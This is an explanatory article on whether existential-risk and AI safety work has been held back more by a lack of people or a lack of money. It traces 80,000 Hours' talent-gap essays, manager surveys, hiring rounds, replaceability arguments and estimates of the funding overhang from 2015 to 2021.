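# Talent and Funding Shortages in Existential Risk and AI Safety Work

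## What it means to be short of people or short of money

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. People who work on these risks try to understand and reduce the danger from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and, increasingly, advanced artificial intelligence. AI safety is the part of this work that concerns AI. Technical researchers study what happens inside AI models, test what the models can do and look for training methods that make them behave as intended. Others draft policy, advise governments and campaign. Since about 2015, people in the field have argued over whether it lacks people or money, and the prevailing answer has changed several times. The answer matters to anyone choosing between a job in the field and a better-paid job elsewhere that would let them donate part of their salary.

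The AI safety field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count posted on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, estimates that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work in 2025, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. (Effective altruism tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.) Some safety workers are at nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities, and others are in university groups. Government bodies employ many too, including about 75 at the UK's AI Security Institute, and AI companies have their own safety teams, with about 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. These numbers are rough. One commenter objected that the count misses researchers who do safety work without the label, while an employee of a Cambridge centre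 listed at 25 staff thought that perhaps a quarter of them belonged in the count. The author accepted both points.

Companies and governments pay for their own teams. Most of the nonprofits depend on philanthropy, and Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and expected to pass $1bn in 2026. The best list of other funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), whose estimates for 2026 include $250m from the OpenAI Foundation, $200m through Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, and $64m through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.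 Many of these figures are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give through one another. A nonprofit often draws on several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), for instance, lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of FAR.AI, a research group.

### Two kinds of shortage

Much of the vocabulary of the dispute comes from a 2015 essay by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. The charity wanted its readers to think less about donating and more about doing the work themselves. It wrote that extra money buys substantial progress in some causes, while in others "the key bottleneck is finding people with a specific skill set."

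A field has a talent shortage when it has money for the work but lacks people with the skills to do it, and a funding shortage when it has those people but lacks the money to employ them. The bottleneck is whichever of the two, people or money, currently limits useful work more.

The essay also offered a more precise test. A cause is short of a particular talent if one more paid worker who has it would produce much more progress than extra funding equal to that worker's salary. For example, if a type of researcher costs $100,000 a year, the field is short of them if it would gain far more from one more than from another $100,000 to spend freely.

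*Constraints on effective altruism*, a reference page on the EA Forum, illustrates the difference with two invented organisations. Each has ten staff and wants to grow. One has $5m a year, enough to employ more people, but has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. The other has under $1m a year, which just covers its current costs, and has had to turn away several suitable people who wrote to ask for work. The page places most real organisations somewhere between these two extremes.

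Organisations have reported both kinds of shortage. The charity evaluator GiveWell said in 2013 that it had the money to hire and was trying to, but still lacked staff. At The Life You Can Save, which promotes giving to charities that help the very poor, Jon Behar said that money was "overwhelmingly the constraining factor" and that he was confident he could find good people if he had more of it. *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, a blog post on hiring at effective altruist organisations, collects his remark with several like it.

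80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, published in 2018 to clear up confusion caused by the first essay, also used another definition. An organisation has a talent shortage, under this definition, when someone who could take a reasonably important job there would do more for it by taking the job than by earning to give (taking a well-paid job elsewhere and donating much of the income). 80,000 Hours admitted in a footnote that the result then depends on what the candidate could earn elsewhere. An organisation that needs a chief operating officer would look less short of talent than one that needs a community organiser, because operating officers could donate more.

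### One hundred leaders

The bottleneck can move between people and money without anyone joining or leaving the field. Suppose every project needs one capable leader and $500,000 a year, and the field has 100 such leaders. The number of projects that run is then either the number of leaders or the annual funding divided by $500,000, whichever is smaller.

| Money per year | Projects that run | Leaders without a project | Idle money | Effect of one more leader | Effect of another $500,000 |
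|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30m | 60 | 40 | none | none | one more project |
| $50m | 100 | none | none | none | none |
| $80m | 100 | none | $30m | one more project | none |

The field has 100 people who could lead projects in every row. With $30m it has a funding shortage, and 40 of them do something else. With $80m it has a talent shortage, and $30m goes unspent. A report that the field "has become short of people" may therefore mean only that a large donor has arrived. The middle row is an oddity of the arithmetic, but in practice, too, sometimes neither another person nor another grant helps without the other.

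The last two columns give marginal values, meaning the extra good that one more person or sum of money does, given what is already there. In the table, each value is either zero or a whole project because every project needs a fixed mix of people and money. Real projects are more flexible, since a leader with a large budget can hire assistants and buy computing time, and a leader with a small one can do more of the work alone.

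Another model lets people and money partly replace each other. In it, the amount of useful work, V, is the square root of L × M, where L is the number of leaders and M is the amount of money. Adding more of either still helps, but it helps less the more of it there already is. One more leader adds about V/(2L), and one more dollar adds about V/(2M). The value of one more leader divided by the value of one more dollar is therefore M/L, the money per leader.

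That ratio, the marginal value of a person divided by the marginal value of a dollar, is the donation equivalent of a hire. It is the sum of money that an organisation would find as valuable as one more suitable employee. With 100 leaders, it is $300,000 when funding is $30m and $800,000 when funding is $80m. The leaders are equally good in both cases, but at the higher level of funding an extra leader adds about 63 per cent more, because there is more money for that person to use, and an extra dollar adds about 39 per cent less. The extra dollar still does some good, so a talent shortage in this looser sense is no reason to stop donating.

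A donation equivalent is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large either of the two quantities is. Imagine an organisation where one more employee would add ten units of useful work and another $100,000 would add five. Its donation equivalent is $200,000. An organisation where the employee would add two units and the $100,000 would add one has the same donation equivalent. The first organisation badly needs both people and money and the second gets little from either, yet a survey would record the same answer for both. When organisations in the field put very high sums on their recent hires in 2018, 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* warned of this problem. An organisation that raises funds easily may name a huge sum because more money is of little use to it, regardless of how good the hire is.

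An organisation can be short of both people and money. In its 2018 clarification, 80,000 Hours described an organisation that would be short of both because it had a simple plan it could repeat many times with little management, but only by using expensive staff with a rare skill. Other organisations are short of neither, because they are held back by a lack of managers or of ideas about what to do next.

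An estimate of a person's value also has to subtract what that person costs. 80,000 Hours started from the extra good the organisation does with the new employee, then subtracted the salary, the time managers spend on hiring and supervision, and any other costs. If somebody else would have taken the job anyway, only the difference between the two people counts. Replaceability is how much of the work would have been done without this person.

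All of this varies with the role. Organisations rarely lack "talent" in general, and 80,000 Hours had come to regret the word by 2018. It preferred to name the people that AI work needed, such as machine learning researchers who understood safety, or people able to run a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff. It gave the same advice in a podcast, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (2020). The needs also change over time. In 2026 Kairos, which runs programmes to bring people into the field, argued that the biggest gap had moved from researchers to generalists, while *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* made the case for the people who find and judge projects for funders. A researcher and a grantmaker can have very different donation equivalents in the same month, so an average for the whole field would be of little use to either.

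Whether people or money is scarcer also varies by cause. In 2015 the head of a group that evaluates animal charities told 80,000 Hours that vegan advocacy groups had plenty of keen volunteers but too little money to employ them. When 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher, the lowest answer was about £100,000 and two were in the millions. The sample is small, but the answers varied widely even within one discipline.

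### Is a talent shortage only a refusal to pay more?

If an organisation has $5m a year and unfilled posts, an economist will ask what salary it offers. A reader's comments at the start of *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* compare hiring to buying onions. When people say there are no onions, they mean there are none at ten rupees a kilo. Similarly, a shortage of researchers is a shortage at the salary offered. If the employer could pay more but doesn't, it is causing its own shortage. If it can't pay more, it is short of money, and the reader wondered whether talent and funding constraints were distinct.

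In the example of the hundred leaders, suppose that plenty of capable people outside the field would lead projects for an extra $300,000 a year in pay, so that each of their projects costs $800,000. The field has $80m, of which $30m is idle. If it pays the higher rate only to newcomers, the idle money covers 37 more projects and the objection is right. But the existing leaders will probably want the same pay. At $800,000 each, $80m covers 100 projects, the same number as before. The shortage now counts as one of funding rather than talent, but no more work gets done.

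80,000 Hours gave a milder version of this. If an organisation with ten equally paid staff raises every salary by 10 per cent to attract one more person, hiring that person costs it about twice the old salary. 80,000 Hours added that people who care little about money will not respond much to a raise.

Then there is the time that training takes. In 2015 80,000 Hours held that the skills for AI safety research took many years to acquire and that few people were interested, so that higher salaries would not help significantly. I'd be cautious with this one

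An economist might reply that many people with doctorates in related subjects earn modest salaries and might switch fields for double the pay. The reader who used the onion example made the same suggestion. 80,000 Hours had already accepted that employers can convert money into staff at some rate if they pay unusually well or wait long enough. So the two sides disagree about how long employers would have to wait, which depends on how much the closest candidates still have to learn.

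A stronger reply is that when an employer cannot easily check the work, a higher salary attracts more applicants without making their judgement any easier to assess. 80,000 Hours asked its readers to imagine paying ordinary computer scientists, with no concern about existential risk, to research the dangers of AI. The questions are vague, nobody can easily tell from day to day whether the research is making progress, and the researchers would struggle to guess which lines of work matter most to the funder. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the person who pays and the person who does the work want different things, and the payer cannot see enough to correct for it.

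GiveWell's experience supports this, though it is only one organisation. *We can't (simply) buy capacity* reports that GiveWell had hired contractors for bookkeeping and simple web development without great difficulty, because its managers could define the job and recognise a suitable résumé. But for charity research, résumés and interviews of an hour or two had predicted almost nothing about how well people would do the work. Some apparent stars turned out badly, and some borderline candidates became outstanding staff.

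The same essay explains why a shortage of supervisors can look like a shortage of recruits. Senior staff had to train new people, check their work and keep reassessing what they could handle, so hiring often reduced how much work GiveWell could do in the short run. Some hires took more time to supervise than they ever saved. Six to twelve months or more could pass between the start of a search and a new employee's first day.

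80,000 Hours illustrates the problem with invented numbers. In its example, each new employee takes up $100,000 worth of a manager's time in a year, and three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000. After subtracting the manager's time, they add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. Raising pay would therefore achieve nothing if it only attracted more applicants like the third, no matter how many applied.

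None of this excuses an employer who pays badly for work that is easy to specify. The objection holds for accountants, software engineers and many operations staff. It also has force for experienced managers and lawyers, who give up the most when they accept a nonprofit salary. When an organisation offers these people far less than they earn elsewhere and cannot hire them, that is mostly a sign that its offer is too low. 80,000 Hours itself advised organisations to think seriously about higher pay for any role they could not fill.

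The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, now seems to agree. In December 2025, it wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders were not receiving promising applications for most of the activities they wanted to see. When it opened a call for founders of new AI safety organisations in September 2026, it described talent as "the most important constraint to impact" and asked applicants to budget for salaries that could compete for top people. If many good founders now come forward, low pay was a large part of the earlier problem, but if posts stay empty at competitive salaries, money cannot end the shortage, at least not soon.

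### Temporary shortages

How soon a shortage will end matters most to someone who is not yet qualified. A shortage is temporary if new supply or a fall in demand ends it within the time a person needs to prepare for the role. The same shortage can therefore be temporary for one person but not for another who can prepare faster.

Suppose the field with $80m and 100 leaders also has 60 more people in training, who will finish in three years. Someone who can be ready in one year will find a funded project that needs a leader, but someone who starts a five-year doctorate today will finish when there are already 160 leaders and only enough money for their 160 projects. Organisations usually describe what they need over the next year or so, while 80,000 Hours pointed out that a person building up skills and contacts is planning for something more like five to 20 years.

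A fall in demand can end the shortage sooner. If the funders cut spending to $30m in the second year, nobody will be looking for new leaders, and 40 of the 100 existing leaders will have no project to lead.

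## The claim of a talent shortage and the hiring rounds of 2015 to 2020

In 2015 many people in effective altruism thought of doing good mainly as giving money away. The movement's most successful organisation was the charity evaluator GiveWell, and its most distinctive career advice was earning to give. Benjamin Todd wrote his essay for 80,000 Hours to change this view. He argued that people had found causes short of money because they had looked for them, and that they might have paid more attention to foreign policy, scientific research and government if they had asked which job a talented young person should take.

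Todd made one exception at the outset. Anyone who thought no intervention was better than giving cash to the world's poorest people should still worry about money, because such a programme can use almost any amount of it.

### Why Todd expected the shortage to grow

AI safety was one of Todd's examples of a cause with more money than people. Elon Musk had recently given $10m through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy had added $1m, which was all it thought the remaining good proposals needed. Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had won large grants for safety work and might not find enough good people to spend the money on. Todd also knew of billionaires who wanted to pay safety researchers but doubted that enough of them existed. Other funders held back because they weren't sure anyone could make progress on the problem and wanted to see a demonstration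 first.

He expected the imbalance to get worse over the next two to five years. He estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold in a couple of years, since many of them had just started very well-paid careers. Open Philanthropy had perhaps $8bn to give away but was granting only tens of millions a year. At a 5 per cent return, the fund would earn $400m a year, so Open Philanthropy would have to give away more than that to shrink it. Spending the $8bn itself over 40 years would take another $200m a year.

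Todd saw nothing that would increase the supply of people as quickly. Existing staff would gain experience and learn to use bigger budgets, but surely not budgets ten times bigger. Outsiders might come once they heard about the money, but they would have to learn the work and earn the trust of funders, and organisations would need time to absorb them.

He called his reasons for expecting the shortage to last beyond five years more speculative. Organisations in the movement had found it easier to win money from outside donors than to hire people who did not share their outlook. The movement also attracted people from finance and technology, who could earn a lot. Money is also easy to move, so any donor can fill a funding shortage once somebody spots it, whereas a team that funders trust takes years to build.

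So Todd wanted fewer people to earn to give and more to do direct work, meaning work on the problem itself. A writer on the EA Forum had recently argued that 50 to 80 per cent of the movement should earn to give in the long run, using as the main example the Against Malaria Foundation, which needs only a couple of staff and can absorb millions of dollars. Todd replied that GiveWell had picked this charity because it needed money more than people, and that using the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre, as the example would lead to the opposite conclusion. He still recommended earning to give to people with a real gift for quantitative trading or technology start-ups, and to those who did not yet know which cause to support. He thought most others should consider a doctorate, a think tank, the civil service or a job at one of the movement's own organisations.

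The forecast was half right. Todd said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2020 that Open Philanthropy had begun giving on a large scale in about 2016 and that the number of people had not grown to match. Donations from people earning to give rose less than he had expected. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reported that 22 such donors together gave $11.1m a year, up from $5.6m in 2016, and expected to give $38.7m a year in five years, about three and a half times as much. These donors were only part of the earning-to-give community. But many organisations were expanding their budgets by more than 50 per cent a year, and 80,000 Hours warned that they could run short of money within five years if they found no new donors.

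### What managers said a recent hire was worth

Todd had suggested checking his claim by asking the leaders of a cause how they would trade donations against new staff. 80,000 Hours did this in August 2017, mostly at a meeting of effective altruist leaders in Oakland, and got 38 responses. It repeated the survey in June 2018 for *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), and got 37 responses from the 55 people it approached. Open Philanthropy supplied five of the respondents in the first year and four in the second, and 80,000 Hours itself supplied three each time. The rest came from GiveWell, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety group) and about a dozen other groups, most of them small.

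In 2018 each manager had to think of a typical recent hire and name the sum in donations that would make them "indifferent about that person having to stop working for you or anyone" for the next three years. The answer is therefore an estimate of the value of three years of one person's work. The wording in 2017 was slightly different, as managers had to imagine that the person had only become available three years later, so the organisation would not yet have trained them.

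| | Responses | Lowest tenth, up to | Median | Highest tenth, from | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior hire, 2017 | 23 | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1m | $1.3m |
| Junior hire, 2018 | 26 | $60,000 | $450,000 | $3.2m | $1.05m |
| Senior hire, 2017 | 24 | $500,000 | $1m | $19m | $8.2m |
| Senior hire, 2018 | 27 | $380,000 | $3m | $20m | $7.4m |

The 2018 medians come to $150,000 a year for a junior employee and $1m a year for a senior one, and Todd thought that few people in these jobs could have donated as much. The junior staff were research assistants, events organisers, administrators and web developers, and the senior staff were chief executives and directors of research or operations.

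Other survey questions also pointed to a shortage of talent, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 to 4, managers in 80,000 Hours' 2018 survey rated their shortage of talent at 2.8 and their shortage of funding at 1.5. The year before, 18 managers had estimated how much more good they would do with twice the money, and how much more with twice as many applicants of the same quality. Their answers averaged 36 per cent for money and 48 per cent for applicants. Those averages alone suggest that the organisations could use both, whereas the same group's median valuation of $1m for a senior hire suggests a more severe shortage of talent.

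Aaron Gertler took over the survey in 2019. *EA Leaders Forum* (Gertler, 2019) lists 33 respondents, ten of them from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute combined. This time the scales had descriptions at each end. A 5 for funding meant that the organisation was considering shrinking to avoid running out of money, and a 5 for talent meant it could not get any of the people it needed or was losing good ones. Managers rated their organisations at about 1 for funding and 3 for talent.

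For three years in a row, the leaders of these organisations felt the lack of staff more than the lack of money. This is decent evidence of how they saw their own organisations, but the dollar figures are much weaker evidence.

A few answers could greatly change the survey averages. 80,000 Hours found that leaving out a single answer cut the 2017 average for a senior hire from $7.6m to $3.6m, so one manager must have named something like $100m. (The 2018 report gives a slightly higher average for the same year.) Single answers affect the median less, but it tripled in 2018, when the wording and some of the respondents had changed. Managers answered quickly and might have remembered the previous year's figures. On one of the harder questions in 2017, many wrote 1/x where they meant x.

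The managers also interpreted the questions differently. Some considered only their own organisation, although 80,000 Hours wanted them to consider the whole world. 80,000 Hours separately asked how much Open Philanthropy should pay to bring in someone able to get a technical safety job at a place like OpenAI or DeepMind. The median of 18 answers was $2.5m. The right answer depends on what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money, and respondents may have assumed different alternatives, such as AI grants the next year or malaria nets in 30 years' time.

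The most serious fault is that the main question was about people the organisation had already hired. It had found, tested and trained them and learnt that they were good, none of which is true of the next applicant. An employer can also badly want to keep its web developer without needing a second one. Web developers appear among the typical junior hires whom managers would have given up large donations to keep, but when 80,000 Hours asked what skills the community as a whole would need more of, nobody chose web development.

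The staff member who wrote the question about previous hires defended it in the comments under 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*. He wrote that managers can judge someone they know, while a question about future hires would have made them guess how well the next search would go. But in retrospect he thought the question was probably a mistake, because readers had taken the values of previous and future hires to be much closer than they are.

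80,000 Hours still held that the figures were useful to someone with a job offer who was deciding whether to earn to give instead. A commenter named Alex disagreed, because an organisation making an offer has already assessed the candidate but still faces most of the training and the risk of a bad fit. The reply was that about half the hiring costs have been incurred by then, and that a donation that funds a new employee leads to the same costs. Alex answered that these organisations were already growing as fast as they were willing to, so an extra donation would probably go on higher salaries, advertising or grants to others. Alex's argument seems stronger. If managers can only take on a few people a year, donations don't use up their time in the way that a new employee does.

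### The hiring rounds

While managers were reporting a shortage, many applicants were failing to get jobs. In 2019 an applicant who had spent a year applying without success described the experience in what became the most upvoted post on the EA Forum. The applicant summed up the message that people like them had heard as "the good news is, we really, really need people working on these things". *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* collected the results of several hiring rounds to find out whether the movement was desperate for researchers. Its author, with whom the post had resonated, had taken a year-long data science course and was about to retrain in statistics because he thought it was.

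Open Philanthropy ran the best-known hiring round from these years, from February to December 2018, to hire five research analysts. The Effective Altruism Foundation also ran a round in November 2018 to hire one person to evaluate grants and another to run operations.

| | Open Philanthropy | Effective Altruism Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | more than 100 with very strong résumés | 66 |
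| Reached interview | 59 | 10 |
| Offered a paid or unpaid trial | 17 | 4 |
| Hired | 5 | 2 |

Open Philanthropy and the Effective Altruism Foundation both filled every post. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's account of its hiring round, called the pool of available people strong, and Open Philanthropy thought several of the applicants it rejected could do well there in future. The Effective Altruism Foundation received its 66 applications in two weeks, although it was outside the cities where the effective altruism movement is concentrated. Peter Hurford, a co-founder of the charity Rethink Charity, said he had no trouble finding junior staff and repeatedly had to turn away strong candidates for senior posts. Applications to Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities, rose from 140 to about 2,000 in a year, for 15 to 20 places.

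In 2017, Carrick Flynn of the Future of Humanity Institute described a severe shortage of people who could do "disentanglement research" and a surplus of people with related skills. Disentanglement research means taking a muddled subject, such as how governments should prepare for advanced AI, and breaking it into questions that other researchers can answer. Flynn wrote that anyone good enough at this would get a job, but that until these researchers made progress, even extremely talented people with other skills could contribute little to AI policy research.

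These records do not refute the surveys, because a rejection rate measures something else. A reader of *A naive analysis* told its author that he had tested one claim with two kinds of evidence, and that his results could not settle it. 80,000 Hours pointed out that a typical hiring process accepts between 1 and 10 per cent of applicants, so an employer that accepted applicants at three times the usual rate would still reject at least 70 per cent of them. The records do show that a capable graduate could not count on a job, although many readers had taken "talent shortage" to mean that one could.

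### How an employer can want people and reject them

In his 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd drew a different conclusion from the Open Philanthropy round than the disappointed applicants did. He recalled that 12 people had done a trial and five got jobs. A foundation with billions of dollars could easily have paid for a sixth, so he reasoned that it must have thought the sixth person would need too much training or be much less useful than the other five. Open Philanthropy itself said that it lacked the capacity to put so many people to work. The two accounts are compatible, since a candidate who needs little supervision is valuable largely because supervisors are scarce.

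Most of the organisations in the surveys had fewer than 30 staff, and together they hired about 30 to 50 people in a year. 80,000 Hours said they had a limited number of places for newcomers, however good the applicants were. A hire who falls out with colleagues can undo the work of several good ones, and new staff need a long time before anyone trusts them with important decisions. Hiring also takes up senior people's time, as GiveWell had found. One manager said in the 80,000 Hours survey of 2017 that the difficulty was "coming to trust and train people rather than a shortage of people" able to do the work eventually.

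A commenter on the forum said that organisations would hire almost anyone for senior jobs who could lead a research group or run operations without much help, but that few people could. For junior jobs, the commenter said, there were many more good candidates than places, and even a manager who only trained beginners could not look after dozens of them. The commenter worried about a 23-year-old consultant who reads that the movement needs good people, gives up a promising career and spends years applying for jobs without success.

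Large differences between applicants can also make an employer choosy. Todd thought the best candidate for a job might well do twice as much good as the next, even with hundreds of applicants. This seems odd at first, since a larger pool should contain more people close to the top.

Whether a larger applicant pool narrows the gap between the best applicant and the second best depends on how ability is distributed. Suppose that applicants' output is spread evenly between 0 and 100. With n applicants, the best beats the second best by 100/(n + 1) on average, which is about 9 points with ten applicants and 1 point with 99. Now suppose that a few people produce far more than the rest, so that the share of people whose output exceeds x falls in proportion to 1/x². The best applicant then produces more than r times as much as the second best with probability 1/r², however many people apply, so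 the median ratio between them is about 1.4. With 1,000 applicants instead of ten, both produce roughly ten times as much, and the gap between them is also roughly ten times larger.

Todd believed that research output looks more like the second case, and he noted that some academics publish several times as many papers as others on the same salary. But an employer also has to be able to tell who is best. 80,000 Hours reported in 2018 that some posts had attracted so many good applicants that employers could not distinguish between the top ones. The person hired then has no particular reason to think that the runner-up would have done worse, even if the true difference between them is large.

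### Replaceability

Whether talent is scarce affects how replaceable an applicant is. Early on, effective altruists used replaceability to argue for earning to give. The argument was that if you turn down a charity job, another idealist will take it and do much the same work, while whoever takes a bank job in your place will probably keep the salary instead of donating it.

By 2020, Todd had come to think this was too simple. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he proposed dividing the difference a person really makes by the good they appear to do. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations appears to save 100 lives. If other surgeons would have saved 90 of those patients anyway, the real figure is ten and the ratio is 10 per cent. A low ratio means the person is easy to replace.

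Todd named four things that affect the ratio. One is diminishing returns. A country with 100,000 doctors already treats its most urgent cases, so one more doctor adds less than the average. Another is the labour market. An extra person willing to be a doctor lowers pay slightly, and hospitals respond by employing somewhat more doctors, but the total rises by less than one. Todd guessed that it rises by half. In Britain, he said, a fixed number of barristers can practise, so a new one displaces another. A young organisation that hires everyone above a certain standard gains one person for each extra applicant who meets it, at least until it reaches its full size.

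Pay also doesn't reflect how good people are, so the market calculation leaves out the extra good done by an unusually able surgeon on a standard salary. Finally, the person who would have had the job does something else, and may do nearly as much good there if they care about the same problem. Todd noticed that this partly offsets the rest. You have either done work that nobody else could have done or freed someone for another job.

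Arden Koehler, who was interviewing Todd, objected that if organisations have only a hundred good jobs, the hundred-and-first candidate has nowhere useful to go. Todd agreed that a lack of places makes people more replaceable, but said the displaced candidate could always earn to give. He advised against dwelling on replaceability. He thought it might typically halve a person's impact, and that the quality of the organisation and the person's fit for the job mattered more and were easier to judge.

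Half may be too high. *A naive analysis* estimates that a junior researcher at GiveWell would direct an extra $2.4m to good charities if nobody else could fill the post, but only $244,000 if the researcher was 10 per cent better than a runner-up who could. That calculation leaves out what the runner-up would do instead. The best figures come from a later survey of similar organisations, the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, which asked about a typical hiring round. On average, respondents valued filling a junior post at $272,222 compared with leaving it empty, and getting their first choice over their second at $88,737. For senior posts the averages were $1,450,000 and $455,278. In both cases about two thirds of the value would remain if the first choice turned the job down and the second took it.

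These estimates are also quick guesses, and they leave out what the second-choice candidate would do elsewhere. But they are about the decision an applicant faces, unlike the questions asked in 2017 and 2018. For someone comparing a job offer with earning to give, the smaller number in each pair is the better starting point if the employer has a good second candidate, and the larger one is better if the post would stay empty.

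### Different causes and the correction of 2018

Another criticism was that the debate lumped different causes together. Spartz (2018), in *“EA” doesn’t have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps*, considered each cause separately. She estimated that charities fighting poverty needed only about ten more people from the movement but could use another $86m a year, equal to the donations of 1,720 people giving $50,000 each. AI organisations needed about 50 people and hardly any money. Animal charities wanted more than 100 people, and whether they lacked money depended on whether one agreed with the official who controlled nearly half of the funding.

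Spartz did not claim much precision for these numbers, and readers soon found problems with them. One supposed that only about 50 people worked on AI safety at the time, which would make a need for 50 more enormous rather than moderate. Another pointed out that the world could use more than ten extra development economists, regardless of how many the charities on GiveWell's list needed. A third thought animal charities lacked staff mostly because they paid badly. Someone also mentioned the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which worked on AI among other dangers and was short of money.

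Animal welfare shows how fast a field's main shortage could change. In 2015 Todd listed it as the main exception to his thesis, because its charities were short of money. Open Philanthropy then started funding the field. By September 2017 its programme officer, Lewis Bollard, considered the lack of people the bigger problem and said things had "really flipped in the last few years".

Todd agreed with Spartz that needs differ by cause. He maintained that, for the causes 80,000 Hours ranked highest, most people who shared its outlook would do more good through direct work than by earning to give. This claim is narrower than the one many readers had taken from his essay, because it depends on the ranking and on the person being able to get a direct-work job.

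In its correction later in 2018, 80,000 Hours accepted part of the blame. It wrote that the term "talent shortage" had made it sound as if any talented person could help, and as if those who failed to get a job had no talent. A shortage often arises because an employer needs a rare combination of skills, so it can mean that most people will not be able to fill the role. 80,000 Hours wrote that AI work needed people able to do disentanglement research and policy experts with the standing to get influential government posts, as well as safety researchers and operations staff. It also pointed out that universities, governments and companies could take on far more people than the movement's own nonprofits.

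The correction separated three claims that readers had treated as one: that a field lacks some skill, that employers value their recent hires, and that employers ought to be hiring more. The first two can be true without the third if a search costs more than the new employee is likely to add. 80,000 Hours suggested that organisations publish how many people applied for each job and how many they hired. It advised readers to test their suitability with little effort, by applying or talking to people in the field, and to keep a backup plan. In April 2019 it added a warning to the top of the 2015 essay and both survey reports, saying that they could mislead anyone who had not read the correction.

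Some shortages had ended before anyone who needed years of training could have helped fill them. Organisations wanted web developers in 2016 but hardly mentioned them a year later. A March 2018 article by 80,000 Hours called operations management one of the movement's biggest bottlenecks, but a year later 80,000 Hours marked the article as somewhat out of date because the job market had changed.

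In 2020 Todd described on the 80,000 Hours podcast how the movement's needs had changed. In about 2012 it had interested people but no money, and 80,000 Hours paid its staff around £15,000 a year. Then large donors arrived, and almost any capable person was useful. By 2020, he said, the movement needed specialists, managers and people able to judge grants, and a new graduate might find it a little harder to get a job than in 2016. He guessed that the number of committed people had been growing by about 30 per cent a year, which nearly triples it in four years, while the money had grown more slowly. The funding overhang, meaning money that donors had committed but could not yet spend well, was therefore probably smaller than before. He added that if the number of people kept growing faster than the money, the movement could end up short of funding again.

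## The funding surplus of 2021 and the shortage after FTX failed

By July 2021 Todd had concluded that money was once again growing faster than the number of people. Technology shares had risen steeply, and the movement had a new donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had taken up the idea of earning to give as a student and later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Todd published his new estimate with 80,000 Hours and asked readers to treat it like notes from a podcast. He had made up many of the figures off the top of his head and had not checked them with the donors.

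### How Todd counted the money and the people

Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46bn to effective altruism. He added up what sympathetic donors owned and meant to give away, and for most of them he did not account for the chance that they would change their minds. Charities already held very little of this money as cash. Moskovitz's fortune and the stakes of FTX's founders made up $39bn of the total. The smaller sources included people who give on GiveWell's advice and members of Founders Pledge, a group of entrepreneurs who promise to donate part of what they make from selling their companies. Todd counted a quarter of the Founders Pledge money but said the right share could be anywhere from 2.5 to 50 per cent.

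He guessed that the total had been about $10bn in 2015, which implies growth of about 37 per cent a year. Most of that growth had come in the last year or two.

Todd based the number of people on surveys. The research group Rethink Priorities had used the movement's 2019 survey to estimate that it had 6,500 active members, with a range from 4,700 to 10,000. Active members were those who rated their own engagement at 3 or more out of 5, and about 2,300 of them chose 4 or 5. The 2020 survey suggested growth of 14 per cent, so Todd estimated that there were 7,400 active members. His own estimates of recent growth ranged from zero to 30 per cent a year, and he thought there was a reasonable chance that the movement had not grown at all in 2020. He later corrected the article because he had mistaken the number of active members for the number of highly engaged ones, which was a third as large.

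Todd estimated that donors were giving only about 1 per cent of the committed money each year, or $420m, with 60 per cent of that coming through Open Philanthropy. Total giving had grown by about 21 per cent a year since 2015, roughly in line with the number of people involved. FTX's founders were so far giving only a few million dollars a year. They had not set up a foundation, and they could not easily sell their stakes.

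### The size of the overhang

Todd illustrated how these trends affected the balance between money and people using what he called "semi-made-up numbers". He assumed that the movement's donors would employ 30 per cent of its members at $100,000 each, and that a fund can pay out 2 per cent a year without ever shrinking. The overhang is the income left after paying those members.

| | 2015 | 2021 |
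|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10bn | $50bn |
| People | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Cost of employing 30 per cent of them | $75m a year | $225m a year |
| Income at 2 per cent | $200m a year | $1bn a year |
| Overhang | $125m a year | $775m a year |

In this example, the number of people triples and the money grows fivefold, but the overhang grows sixfold because it is the difference between two growing sums. The overhang would have grown in dollars even if money and people had grown at the same rate.

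Todd's other method compared the money with the value of members' future work. He guessed that a member's work was worth between $50,000 and $500,000 a year and that the average career had 20 years left. For 7,400 people this comes to between $7.4bn and $74bn, with a central guess of about $20bn. The money was probably worth more than the members' future work, whereas economists usually think the opposite is true of the economy as a whole.

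Both methods depend on how fast donors want to spend. Todd noted that a fund meant to last 30 years, about the length of a career, could pay out 3 or 4 per cent a year, which would make the overhang even larger. A reader who expected advanced AI by about 2030 thought donors should spend about 10 per cent a year. At that rate, $46bn would pay out $4.6bn a year, about 11 times what donors were giving.

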